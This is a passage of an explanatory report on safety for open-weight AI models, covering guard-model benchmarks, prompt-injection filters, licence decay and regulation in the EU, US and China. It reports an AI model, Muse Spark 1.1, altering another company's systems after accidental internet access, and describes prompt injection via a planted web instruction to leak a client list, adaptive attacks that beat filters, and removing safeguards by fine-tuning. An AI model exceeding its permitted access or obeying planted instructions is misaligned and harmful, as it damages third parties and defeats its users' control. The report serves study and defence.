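Inan and colleagues score guards by the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall is the share of violating messages that a guard catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The area summarizes both across every possible cut-off for flagging a message. A perfect guard scores 1. On Meta's own test, where about half the examples break the policy, random guessing would score about 0.5.

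| Guard | Meta's test, questions | Meta's test, answers | OpenAI's moderation test | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.945 | 0.953 | 0.847 | 0.626 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.764 | 0.769 | 0.856 | 0.588 |
| Perspective, a Google tool for online comments | 0.728 | 0.699 | 0.787 | 0.532 |

Llama Guard led on Meta's test, but it had an advantage because Meta had trained it on that policy and the other tools had been built for different ones. The results on other organizations' tests are more informative. Llama Guard roughly tied with OpenAI's service on OpenAI's own data, and came first on ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, though with a much lower score. Editing the policy also helped a little. On OpenAI's test, Llama Guard scored 0.837 with Meta's categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's, and 0.872 with two to four examples added per category.

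Some of the detailed scores are based on very little data. The full dataset had 89 questions about suicide and self-harm, of which only about 22 were in the test set. The team also acknowledged that all the fine-tuning data was in English, that the guard may lack the knowledge to judge some messages, and that hostile instructions in the text it reads might mislead it.

### What later versions changed

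Llama Guard 2 replaced the six original categories with ones based on the MLCommons taxonomy, and Llama Guard 3 extended coverage to eight languages and tool use. The *Llama Guard 3 8B* model card on Microsoft's cloud platform reports better results than Llama Guard 2 with far fewer false positives, again on Meta's internal test.

Llama Guard 4, released in 2025, reads images as well as text. Meta made it by cutting down Llama 4 Scout, a larger model in which each layer has one shared block that handles every token and sixteen specialised blocks that handle only some. Meta kept the shared block in each layer, discarded the others, and trained the rest as a guard with 12 billion parameters, small enough for a single graphics chip. Its model card gives results for checking answers on an in-house test, including F1, which combines precision and recall in one figure, where 100% is perfect.

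| Material | Recall | False alarm rate | F1 | Change in F1 from Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 69% | 11% | 61% | +8 points |
| Text in seven other languages | 43% | 3% | 51% | 0 |
| Text with one image | 41% | 9% | 38% | +8 points |
| Text with several images | 61% | 9% | 52% | +17 points |

These numbers are lower than a developer might expect from the 2023 scores. Llama Guard 4 missed nearly a third of violating answers in English and more than half in the other languages (French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai). The false alarm rate was also lower in those languages, which suggests that the guard flags content less readily outside English. A developer could probably catch some of the missed violations by lowering the cut-off for those languages, but this would cause more false alarms, and the developer would need labelled messages in each language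 to choose the cut-off.

More training won't solve everything, because judging content about defamation, intellectual property and elections can require up-to-date facts, as Meta points out. A guard model can't detect a false claim about yesterday's polling hours if its training data ended a year ago. Cloudflare gives its customers the same warning about the Llama Guard model in its filtering product in *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI*.

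### Why most flags can be wrong

Recall and false alarm rates don't tell a developer how many flags will be correct. That also depends on how rare violations are.

Suppose the veterinary app handles 1,000,000 messages, of which 1 in 1,000 breaks its policy. Its guard catches 90% of violating messages (its recall) and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones (its false alarm rate). It catches 900 of the 1,000 violating messages and misses 100, but it also flags 19,980 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Only about 4% of its 20,880 flags are correct.

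On a test in which half the messages break the policy, the same guard would raise 450,000 correct flags and 10,000 false ones per million messages, for a precision of 98%. The precision is higher only because more of the messages break the policy, so a developer who expects the precision from a balanced benchmark in a live app will find it much lower.

With Llama Guard 4's published English figures, the veterinary app would catch 690 violations, miss 310 and flag 109,890 harmless messages, so fewer than 1 flag in 100 would be correct. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since guard test sets tend to contain many borderline cases and most questions about worming tablets are easy to classify. Still, the start-up should measure the false alarm rate on its own traffic before it lets the guard block anything.

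How much these errors matter depends on what the app does with a flagged message. A 2% false alarm rate is a nuisance if the app asks the user to rephrase, but if it suspends the account, 19,980 innocent people lose access. The usual remedy is to send flagged messages to a slower and better check, as DeepSeek's service does. If a second guard had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would flag 810 of the real violations and about 400 of the false alarms, so two thirds of the final flags would be correct. However, missed violations would rise from 100 to 190, and two guards trained on similar data are likely to make many of the same mistakes.

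### Three other designs

Other developers have made different choices about what a guard returns and who writes its policy.

| Guard model | Built on | Parameters | Verdict | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Llama 4 Scout | 12 billion | Safe or unsafe, with categories | 14 default categories, which the developer can edit |
| ShieldGemma | Gemma 2 | 2, 9 or 27 billion | Prediction of risk | Four types of harm |
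| Qwen3Guard | Qwen3 | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | Safe, controversial or unsafe, with a category | Nine categories, applied strictly or loosely |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | gpt-oss | 20 or 120 billion | Written reasoning, then a verdict | Written by the developer |

Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) covers sexually explicit material, dangerous content, harassment and hate speech. Google trained it mainly on synthetic data, which avoids much of the slow hand-labelling that Meta's first Llama Guard needed. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) moderates images.

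The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes two problems with earlier guards that Alibaba's Qwen team designed Qwen3Guard to address. First, earlier guards check an answer only once it is complete, but chat apps display answers word by word, so a user may read half of a harmful answer before the guard checks it. Qwen3Guard has a streaming version that classifies each token as the main model produces it, though it is somewhat less accurate. Second, two labels, "safe" and "unsafe", don't suit companies with different standards, so Qwen3Guard adds a third, "controversial". To create it, the team trained a strict and a lenient guard on half of the data, had both label the other half, and marked the examples on which they disagreed, then swapped the halves and repeated the process. These may not be the examples on which people would disagree.

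The nine categories also include one for politically sensitive topics, which covers deliberately spreading false information about government actions, historical events or public figures. Meta's list has no close equivalent. A deployer that uses either guard unmodified also adopts its developer's view of what needs filtering.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard gives the deployer more control. *CourtGuard* (2026), which uses it as a comparison, describes the standard set-up, in which the deployer puts a detailed written policy in one part of the input and the material to be judged in another, and chooses how much the model should reason. The model returns its reasoning separately from its verdict, so a deployer who disagrees with the verdict can read the reasoning and may find that the policy was ambiguous. The drawback is that these models are much bigger than Llama Guard and write out an argument,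 where Llama Guard writes a word or two.

Each company's tests favour its own guard. Google reported that its ShieldGemma beat Llama Guard by 10.8 percentage points on public benchmarks. In Alibaba's tests, ShieldGemma scored below Llama Guard, and Alibaba's own Qwen3Guard beat both.

| Guard model | Average F1, English questions | Average F1, English answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 79.4 | 70.7 |
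| Llama Guard 4 | 75.9 | 67.5 |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion parameters | 70.4 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3Guard, 4 billion parameters | 89.3 | 83.7 |

Different measures may explain part of this. Google's measure covers all cut-offs, while F1 is calculated at one cut-off, so a guard that ranks messages well but has a poorly chosen default cut-off can do well on Google's measure and badly on F1. Google was also comparing its guard with an early Llama Guard. Llama Guard 4 scored below Llama Guard 3 in both of Alibaba's averages, which is more surprising because Meta says the newer version roughly matches or exceeds the older one. Alibaba competes with Meta, but it has no obvious reason to favour one Llama Guard over another.

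Alibaba's averages also overstate Qwen3Guard's performance, because they use whichever of its strict and loose settings did better on each benchmark, while a deployer has to pick one. For questions, the largest Qwen3Guard averages 90.0 this way, but about 86 if it stays on either setting throughout, which is slightly below the 87.0 of a rival guard called PolyGuard. The gap arises because the benchmarks differ in how strictly they define harmful content. On ToxicChat the loose setting scored 82.8 and the strict one 68.9, while on Aegis, another collection of labelled messages, the strict setting scored 91.4 and the loose one 76.0. Meta left competitors out of its Llama Guard 4 results for a related reason, arguing that guards trained on different policies can't be compared directly. That is a fair point, so a deployer learns rather little from any company's comparison of guards.

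Alibaba says Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects, but about 94% of its training data was in 13 of them, and nearly half was in Chinese or English. For most of the other languages, the guard presumably relies on what the underlying Qwen3 model had already learned.

### Following a policy that someone else wrote

If safety is a downstream job, a guard needs to apply the deployer's policy, and most of the tests above don't measure this. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) measures it for 10 general-purpose models and 5 guards that accept custom policies. The team is from ByteDance and the University of Melbourne, and ByteDance makes one of the general-purpose models but none of the guards.

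The test has 1,000 conversations, averaging about 13 turns each, and three policies for each conversation. The easiest policy has about 16 independent rules. The middle one has about 29, including exceptions that waive a rule and conditions that make one stricter. The hardest expresses rules of this kind through an invented set of concepts, so a model can't rely on what it learned about safety in training. The model has to name exactly the rules the conversation broke, usually about six. The figures below are the percentage of cases in which it got the whole set right.

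| Model and method | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B, whole policy at once | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B, whole policy at once | 36.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B, one rule at a time | 37.5 | 28.4 | 5.2 |

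Getting every rule right is a strict standard, and a deployer often only needs to know whether a message broke any rule. The hardest policies are also deliberately strange. Other AI models largely built the benchmark, writing the conversations and policies and deciding the correct answers by majority vote, though human experts agreed with over 90% of the answers they sampled. But real policies contain exceptions, and a guard that handles them correctly in only 2% of cases is not usefully applying the policy.

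The larger gpt-oss-safeguard went from 2.0% to 42.3% on exceptions and conditions when it judged one rule at a time. This suggests that it can often apply a single rule and its exceptions, but does much worse when it has to apply all the rules together. A long policy could therefore be split into single questions. Somebody would have to work out in advance which exceptions bear on which rule, and a 29-rule policy would need 29 checks for each conversation, which a bank can afford more easily than a three-person start-up.

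Three smaller guards, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, did worse even when they handled one rule at a time. The best of them, FlexGuard, got 26.7% of cases exactly right on independent rules, and the worst got none. The strongest general-purpose models beat every guard that had to read the whole policy, so a deployer with a complicated policy may be better off paying for a frontier model than downloading a free guard. These were the leading models of mid-2026, and newer ones probably do better.

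Zhang and colleagues did not test Llama Guard, ShieldGemma or Qwen3Guard, which they regard as tied to fixed categories. In Meta's 2023 results, Llama Guard adapted to OpenAI's categories. This doesn't really contradict Zhang and colleagues, because swapping one list of familiar harms for another is much easier than following 29 rules that modify one another.

### Filters for agents and code

Meta's Purple Llama tools offered little for agents when they launched in 2023. Willison complained then that Meta's materials mentioned prompt injection only once and described it incorrectly. Prompt injection means planting instructions in something a model will read, such as a web page, so that the model follows them instead of its user's. Llama Guard is not designed to stop this, since the planted text may contain nothing offensive or illegal.

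Meta's first tool for this purpose was Prompt Guard, a small classifier that checks only for attacks. Meta offers the second version as an 86-million-parameter model for attacks in English and other languages, and a 22-million-parameter model for developers who work only in English and have little computing power. Prompt Guard is hundreds of times smaller than most language models, small enough for an app to run on everything an agent reads.

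Code Shield, the filter for insecure code, uses fixed rules to find known bad patterns, such as outdated encryption. *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026), a guide to using Meta's tools with a coding agent, reports that on labelled examples 96% of Code Shield's warnings were correct (precision) and it caught 79% of the insecure code (recall). Vaughan recommends it as a quick first check before a company's normal security scans.

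CyberSec Eval is a set of tests and doesn't block anything. Meta's second version added harmless requests that sound like attacks, to catch models that refuse too much, and the third tested models on deceptive emails and attacks they carry out by themselves. According to Meta's *Llama Protections*, the fourth also measures defensive skills, such as repairing security flaws automatically. A developer can use the results to choose a model or to decide which filters it needs.

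LlamaFirewall combines the filters Prompt Guard 2 and Code Shield for use with agents, and adds an auditor called AlignmentCheck that comes closer to alignment. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes AlignmentCheck as "still experimental". Meta uses LlamaFirewall in its own products.

AlignmentCheck looks for signs that an agent is no longer doing what the user asked. Suppose a clinic tells an agent to reorder vaccines, and a supplier's web page contains a planted instruction to send out the clinic's client list. A content filter might pass every message. But Meta's *AlignmentCheck* explains that the tool compares the agent's whole record of reasoning and actions with the user's stated goal, so it could flag emailing the list as unrelated to reordering vaccines. The tool uses a general-purpose language model prompted with a few examples. In Meta's experiments,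 that model was Llama 4 Maverick, as DeepLearning.AI reports in *Cybersecurity for Agents*.

Meta tested the system on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks in which attackers try to hijack an agent.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks the agent completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 alone | 7.5% | Little change |
| AlignmentCheck alone | 2.9% | |
| Prompt Guard 2 and AlignmentCheck | 1.75% | 42.7% |

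The combination stopped about nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. It also lowered the agent's usefulness by five percentage points, a loss of about one in ten of the tasks it would have completed. For an agent that handles client records, this is probably a good tradeoff.

False alarms could make the trade-off worse on long tasks. On a private dataset, AlignmentCheck detected 83% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 2.5%. If an agent's task included 40 checks, each with an independent 2.5% chance of a false alarm, 64% of harmless tasks would set off at least one. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, so the true figure would probably be lower, but false alarms can still be a serious problem for an agent that runs for hours.

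Meta measured only a modest loss of usefulness on AgentDojo, but outside tests of other companies' defences suggest the loss might be larger on other work. *AutoDojo* (2026) ran several defences on AgentDojo and on a second set of tasks, AgentDyn. A defence called Progent preserved the agent's usefulness on AgentDojo but not on AgentDyn. With no defence and nobody attacking them, two agents completed 46.7% and 36.7% of their AgentDyn tasks. With Progent, each completed under 7%, and with a filter called PIGuard, they completed 25.0% and 5.0%.

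The other reason is that real attackers adapt. When *AutoDojo* adjusted its attacks to PIGuard, their success rate rose from 6.6% to 14.8% for one agent and from 6.8% to 13.4% for the other. Vaughan notes that Meta measured its 1.75% figure against attacks that did not adapt, and cites research by Zhan and colleagues (2025) in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against several leading defences. Better design seems to help. In *AutoDojo*'s tests, the ROPE defence preserved most of the agents' usefulness and remained fairly effective against the adjusted attacks.

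An agent can also go wrong without being attacked or breaking a content policy, for example by ordering 500 vials instead of 50. In *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, Mozilla.ai tested open guard models on prompt injection and on faulty function calls, the commands an agent uses to operate its tools. Some models were promising on prompt injection, but the team found critical gaps on function calls.

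### What the tools can settle

A guard model can sort content under a written policy well enough to be useful if the policy is simple and the developer has measured the errors on its own traffic. LlamaFirewall can also catch some cases in which an agent has been turned against its user. For the veterinary start-up, these tools cover much of what Meta recommends in its guides, at a price it can probably afford. But like any system-level safeguard, they offer no protection against someone who leaves them out or switches them off.

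Using these tools to judge a system more capable than the guard is much harder. When Heron-Vet recommends a dose with more confidence than its own calculations support, the answer breaks no content rule, so the guard would have to work out the right dose itself to flag the problem. Code Shield can find weak encryption in 40,000 lines of code, but it can't check whether the program does what the clinic wanted.

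AlignmentCheck comes closest in the set to checking goals, but it has the same difficulty. It judges the agent against the user's request, so it is of little use when the request is vague or harmful. It also relies on the agent's written reasoning, and Vaughan points out that it has less to work with when a model writes little down. Above all, the auditor has to understand how each step serves the goal. The auditor can easily see that emailing a client list doesn't help an agent order vaccines. It is much harder to judge a plan that the auditor could not have devised or followed, and a deployer can't fix this by installing a stronger auditor if the agent is already the most capable model available to them.

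## Do downstream developers take on the work, and must they?

A filter protects only the people who run it, so leaving safety to downstream developers works only if they do the filtering and testing. There is little evidence on whether they do. Researchers have done very large studies of what downstream developers publish on Hugging Face, but those developers leave little public record of what they do on their own machines.

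### How use restrictions fade

Many upstream developers attach limits to their models, such as a ban on surveillance or malware, and expect them to apply to every derivative. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) checked whether the limits stay visible in those derivatives. They took an October 2025 snapshot of 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face and used tags, model cards and repository names to work out which models came from which. They identified 1,033,781 links between a parent model and its offspring, covering fine-tuning, compression, merging (combining the weights of several models) and a few other operations.

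A program then searched each licence for signs of a restriction, such as "must not" in the same sentence as "hate speech". On a test set of 200 licence texts, 96% of the restrictions it reported were real, and it found 91% of those that existed. The team started from 1,916 restricted models that had no parent model and traced their 133,812 descendants through up to ten steps of derivation.

Visible restrictions faded with a half-life of 1.31 steps. If every model at the start of a chain has a restriction, the fitted curve implies that about 59% would still have one after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three. So if Alder bans the use of Heron for surveillance, and Heron is then fine-tuned, merged and compressed, someone who downloads the resulting model has perhaps one chance in five of finding a restriction in its licence. Losses were substantial in the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

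The team also checked whether the public record was good enough to tell which rules applied to each model, given its own licence and those of its ancestors. After one step, it was for only 38% of models. The share rose above half at some points between steps two and four, then fell to 26% at step six and 9% at step seven. Xu and colleagues call the depth at which this share drops below 20% the "governance horizon", and put it at seven steps. The term is a little too reassuring, since by the same measure nobody can audit most models after a single step.

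This happens because a fine-tuned model gets its parent's abilities automatically, through the weights, but the licence is a separate file that somebody has to copy. For comparison, Xu and colleagues looked at PyPI, a public library of Python software packages, where each package has a machine-readable list of the packages it depends on. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average strictness of licences there fell from 1.00 to 0.42 in two steps, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 for the next three. This suggests that openness alone isn't the problem, but the comparison is loose, because it began with packages under the GPL, a licence written to bind later versions, and it measured average strictness instead of the share of packages with a restriction.

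Hugging Face could fix some of this. In simulations, a rule that filled in missing licences from a model's ancestors had no effect on the horizon at enforcement levels below 50%, because many chains contain no ancestor with a clear licence to copy. A rule that every model must declare a licence, with a restrictive default if there is nothing to inherit, moved the horizon to about 8.5 steps at 50% enforcement and 19.8 at 75%. Part of that gain is artificial, because a default fills the gap in the record without showing what the original developer wanted.

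These figures describe paperwork, so they don't show how developers behave. A fine-tuner may drop the licence file and still filter every message, or copy the file and ignore it. Legal duties can also still apply after they disappear from the public record. But a developer who never sees a restriction will follow it only by chance, so the study is decent evidence against assuming that duties pass intact from one developer to the next.

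### Model cards and what nobody has counted

A downstream developer also needs to know what the upstream developer tested and what went wrong. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026.

| Found with the model | Share of the 500 models |
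|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 85.0% |
| Fields about safety | 75.2% |
| An acceptable use policy | 21.2% |

Three quarters of the cards have safety fields, but many of these contain only a warning that the model may produce harmful content. They don't describe the tests, the failures the developer saw, or the kinds of attack that made the model worse. The cards also seldom disclose whether the developer trained the model on another model's outputs, so a fine-tuner can't tell where its tendency to refuse certain questions came from.

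Chae and colleagues counted safety-related keywords in each model card and found almost no relation between the count and the number of downloads. The developer mattered a good deal, as Meta's and Google's cards had many such keywords and the Qwen cards few. Counting keywords is a crude measure, since a card can mention information security without saying anything useful about it. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, which made up 19.2% of the sample, but the model cards and licences don't refer to it. American courts have generally been sceptical of terms that users had no real notice of, so a policy that the model card never mentions probably binds very few people.

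The sample consists of the most popular models, so we can infer little from it about the many less popular derivatives. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many apps built on open weights run a guard model. Download figures for Llama Guard can't replace that count, because a single download might protect a million users or never be used. Nobody seems to have measured how often fine-tuners repeat the upstream developer's safety tests after changing a model either, though ordinary fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken the safety training.

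*AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Focuses on These Areas* (China National Radio, 2026) quotes Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of China's internet regulator, as saying that China urgently needs routine professional testing of safety guardrails and of back doors in open-source components. Until someone does that testing, any claim that downstream developers look after safety or neglect it is mostly an assumption.

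### What each party could do

The Partnership on AI workshop on open models drew up 15 measures for reducing risk and named the main and supporting actors for each. The assignments are spread rather unevenly among those actors.

| Party | Main actor for | Supporting actor for | Examples of its main tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream developer | 12 measures | None | Testing for misuse, guidance, durable safeguards |
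| Fine-tuner | 1 measure | At least 6 measures | Safety measures for a particular use |
| Hosting platform | 5 measures | 1 measure | Moderating uploads, withdrawing models |
| App maker | 6 measures | 1 measure | Monitoring use, labelling AI output |

The fine-tuner can change the model more than anyone else after release, yet has the main role in only one measure, which it shares with the app maker. Testing the changed model is a supporting task. This might fairly reflect what fine-tuners could manage at the time of the April 2024 workshop, and Srikumar and colleagues expected fine-tuners to deserve closer attention from policymakers as that part of the industry matured. But if the list is roughly right, an upstream developer can't treat safety as mainly somebody else's work.

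Fine-tuners can still screen the data they add, test the result, keep or strengthen the safeguards they received, and tell the next developer what they changed. App makers can filter, monitor, and give users a way to report problems.

Before publishing a model, hosting platforms could check its documentation, including whether anyone has tested the model. This would reach the derivatives that Xu and colleagues found poorly documented, and the checks would happen at upload, when the person who knows what changed is still paying attention. But developers who post a new version every few days would find the checks a nuisance, and a platform that approves models starts to look like their publisher, with the legal worries that brings.

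The measures could work together against, for example, sexual images of real people made without their consent. An upstream developer can keep such material out of the training data, a fine-tuner can build in filters, a platform can remove models tailored to produce the images, and an app maker can detect the images and take reports of them. If one party fails, the others may still prevent some of the harm.

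### Should responsibility follow control?

Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source website system Drupal and supports open weights, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that responsibility for harm should fall on whoever controlled the choices that made it possible. Under this principle, the developer answers for how it trained and released the model, the company that builds a product answers for what it lets the product do, and users answer for deliberate misuse. Several of them may be responsible for the same incident, because each had a separate chance to prevent it.

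His argument is strongest for agents. A model can write a command to delete a database, but the command runs only if someone has given the agent access to that database. The product builder decides whether the agent may delete things, whether a person has to approve first, and whether anyone can undo the deletion. Alder can't make these decisions for a product it has never seen.

Drupal is his other example. The project isn't responsible when somebody uses its code to run a fraudulent shop. It is responsible for how it handles security flaws, so its security team keeps a reported flaw private while it prepares a repair, then publishes the repair and tells site owners to upgrade. By the same reasoning an AI developer that gives up control over use still controls its testing, its documentation and its response to bug reports. (The analogy isn't perfect, since a Drupal patch removes a known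 flaw from code that people can read, and nobody can patch a model's judgement in the same way.)

For rules that apply before any harm happens, Buytaert compares AI to cars. Governments require manufacturers to meet safety standards, drivers to pass tests and bars to hold licenses, and each rule applies to whoever controls the relevant decision. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, similarly calls on governments to require developers, hosts, deployers and users each to meet cybersecurity obligations for the systems they control.

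Many small deployers have control they can't use. The veterinary start-up is free to test Heron-Vet however it likes, but to do this well it would need labelled examples, staff who know how to attack a model, and some idea of what Alder trained the model on. It has money for perhaps one of these, and it can't buy the training information at all if Alder won't publish it. Srikumar and colleagues make a related point about outside audits, which need skilled auditors, and very few exist yet.

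Buytaert writes in a heading that responsibility should follow "meaningful control", and the word "meaningful" could answer part of the objection. A start-up has meaningful control over whether its app may email a client list, but very little over a flaw that nobody could find without the training data. The principle would return responsibility for such a flaw to Alder. Read this way, it supports giving upstream developers a much larger share of responsibility than people usually assume. An upstream developer could then either publish more information, which would give deployers control they can use, or withhold it and remain responsible.

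### The rules in the European Union

The EU's AI Act puts some duties on providers of general-purpose models and others on those who build or use systems based on them. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required model providers to keep technical documentation for regulators, give downstream developers the information they need to build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

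Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that the 2025 draft's transparency rules left out qualifying open-source models, while its copyright rules covered every model. The exemption is a problem for the view that safety is a downstream job, because it removes the duty to inform downstream developers. In exchange, the provider has to publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, which helps but is less than a regulator could otherwise demand.

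To qualify, a developer that publishes a model's weights must also license the model so that people can use, change and redistribute it freely. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines rule out licences that forbid commercial use or restrict users above a certain size. Under these guidelines, Llama 3.1 would not qualify because of its limit of 700 million monthly users, while a model under Apache 2.0, such as Muse Glimmer, could.

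The exemption also ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training takes more than 10^25 calculations. Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering, whether or not they publish the weights. The threshold misses some capable open models. DeepSeek reported training the base model for R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active for each token. The usual estimate of training compute is six times the active parameters times the tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 calculations, a third of the threshold. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, but it must then show that the model poses systemic risk.

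A fine-tuner can become the provider of a new model under the Act. The Commission's guidelines set the cutoff at one third of the computing power used to train the original. If the fine-tuner doesn't know that figure, the cutoff is a third of the Act's 10^25-operation threshold for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 operations for any other. If the model doesn't have systemic risk, a company that exceeds the cutoff has to document only its own changes. The Commission expected few companies to exceed it. The rule is easy to apply but has little to do with safety, since a very small amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour a great deal.

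Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the copyright chapter covers matters such as respecting websites' instructions to automated crawlers, and the safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Özcan and colleagues report that, because developers can't monitor open weights after release, the Code encourages them to put more effort into pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to downstream users.

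In the Commission's August 2025 list of signatories, Mistral, Google and OpenAI had signed the whole Code, and xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot weren't on the list. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show that it complies in some other way.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the EU AI Act's duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but left the basic duties of model providers in place.

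### The rules in the United States and China

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and must publish a summary of their risk assessments by the time they release a new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law counts making a model available for others to modify or copy as deploying it, so publishing the weights doesn't exempt a company. It puts no comparable duty on a small firm that fine-tunes a frontier model, because the firm itself hasn't used enough computing power to pass the threshold.

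California's regulators still have to decide how the law will work in practice, and Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect those decisions to matter well beyond the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is close to the Californian law. It has the same revenue threshold and also requires developers to publish frameworks, but it gives them 72 hours to report an incident. Like California's law, it doesn't exempt open weights.

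In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) reported in August 2026 that the federal government, by contrast, had "apparently" left open-weight models out of its voluntary safety review of AI models. The exclusion was uncertain because the government had published very little about the programme. He attributed it partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association against restrictions on open models.

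MacCarthy thinks the exclusion makes no sense, citing Meta as an example. During a cybersecurity test, an outside tester's mistake gave Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 access to the internet, and the model altered another company's systems. At the time, Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version. He argues that it would be odd if publishing the weights exempted the newer model from the tests its predecessor needed. This seems right. A review before release matters more for a model that nobody can recall, because it is the last point at which a failed test can stop the release.

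A review can also test what a model can do without its safeguards, and that result stays useful whatever people do to the model later. This answers the usual objection that testing is pointless if anyone can strip out the safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy responds instead that people can remove safeguards from closed models too, by fine-tuning or by training another model on the outputs. That argument is weaker, because a company that hosts a model can watch for such attempts and close the account.

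A review needs some consequence for a model that fails. MacCarthy would ban it, and argues that a ban could work reasonably well because most people get models from platforms and cloud companies subject to American law. He concedes that foreign hosts are a problem, and proposes cooperation with China. Buytaert would set a higher bar, blocking a release only on clear evidence that it would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger instead of moving the download to another country. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open model met the first condition, but he expected one to eventually.

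In China, the main recent document is *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, which TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, released in September 2026 under the guidance of the internet regulator. The framework describes different weaknesses in open and closed models. People can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms, and nobody can repair every copy. The rules inside a closed model are opaque and hard for outsiders to audit, and users can't adjust them. This is more even-handed than most of the Western debate. The framework calls for separate responsibilities for model developers, service providers and users, and has separate guidance for development, deployment, operation and use.

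TC260 wants model developers and open-source communities to work together more closely. According to the summary by Tse and colleagues, it advises both to strengthen their rules on disclosing risks, define prohibited uses clearly and specify who has which security obligations. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* already listed open-source security among the measures in the framework's 2025 version.

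The framework is guidance and has no legal force. In *AI Safety Governance, Upgraded Again!*, an interview published by 华侨网 (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng called it a yardstick that regulators can use to supervise companies, so a Chinese developer would be unwise to ignore it. The interviewer also described it as drawing red lines for people who download and use open models. China's binding rules for generative AI, from 2023, apply mainly to whoever offers a service to the public, and Özcan and colleagues describe them as concerned more with content, intellectual property and user rights than with the particular dangers of advanced models. In this narrow respect, Chinese law does treat safety as a downstream duty, because a company that offers an open model to the public is responsible for what the model produces.

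### A customer service bot that gives dangerous advice

Suppose a Belgian retailer of heating appliances downloads Heron, fine-tunes it on 100,000 old customer chats, and puts the resulting chatbot on its website in January 2027. A customer asks about a gas heater that keeps switching itself off. The chatbot tells her to tape over a sensor. She does, and is hospitalized with carbon monoxide poisoning.

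Suppose Heron has 30 billion parameters and Alder trained it on 10 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate, training took 1.8 × 10^24 calculations, which is enough for the Commission to consider Heron a general-purpose model but well below the threshold for systemic risk. Under the AI Act, Alder had to have a copyright policy and provide a summary of its training content. If its licence didn't qualify for the open-source exemption, it also had to give documentation to regulators and information to the retailer. The Act didn't require Alder to test Heron's advice about gas.

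The retailer's chats come to about 50 million tokens, so the fine-tuning took roughly 9 × 10^18 calculations, about 1/200,000 of the original training. The retailer would have had to use some 67,000 times as much computation to become the provider of a new model. It does count as both the provider and the deployer of the chatbot system. But a customer service bot is not normally a high-risk system, so the Act mainly required the retailer to tell customers that they were talking to a machine. The Act did not require it to test the bot after fine-tuning or to install a guard model.

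The injured customer would have a better claim under product liability law. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. She would have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that anyone was careless. The retailer is the obvious defendant, because the directive treats a company as a product's manufacturer if it substantially modifies the product or develops it for its own use.

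Even so, she might lose, because the directive's preamble says that information is not a product. In 2021, under the older directive, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a woman who had followed a health tip in an Austrian newspaper. The tip said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours, when it should have said minutes. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot's bad advice comes from a fault in how the software works, which seems different from a misprint, but no court has settled whether the difference matters.

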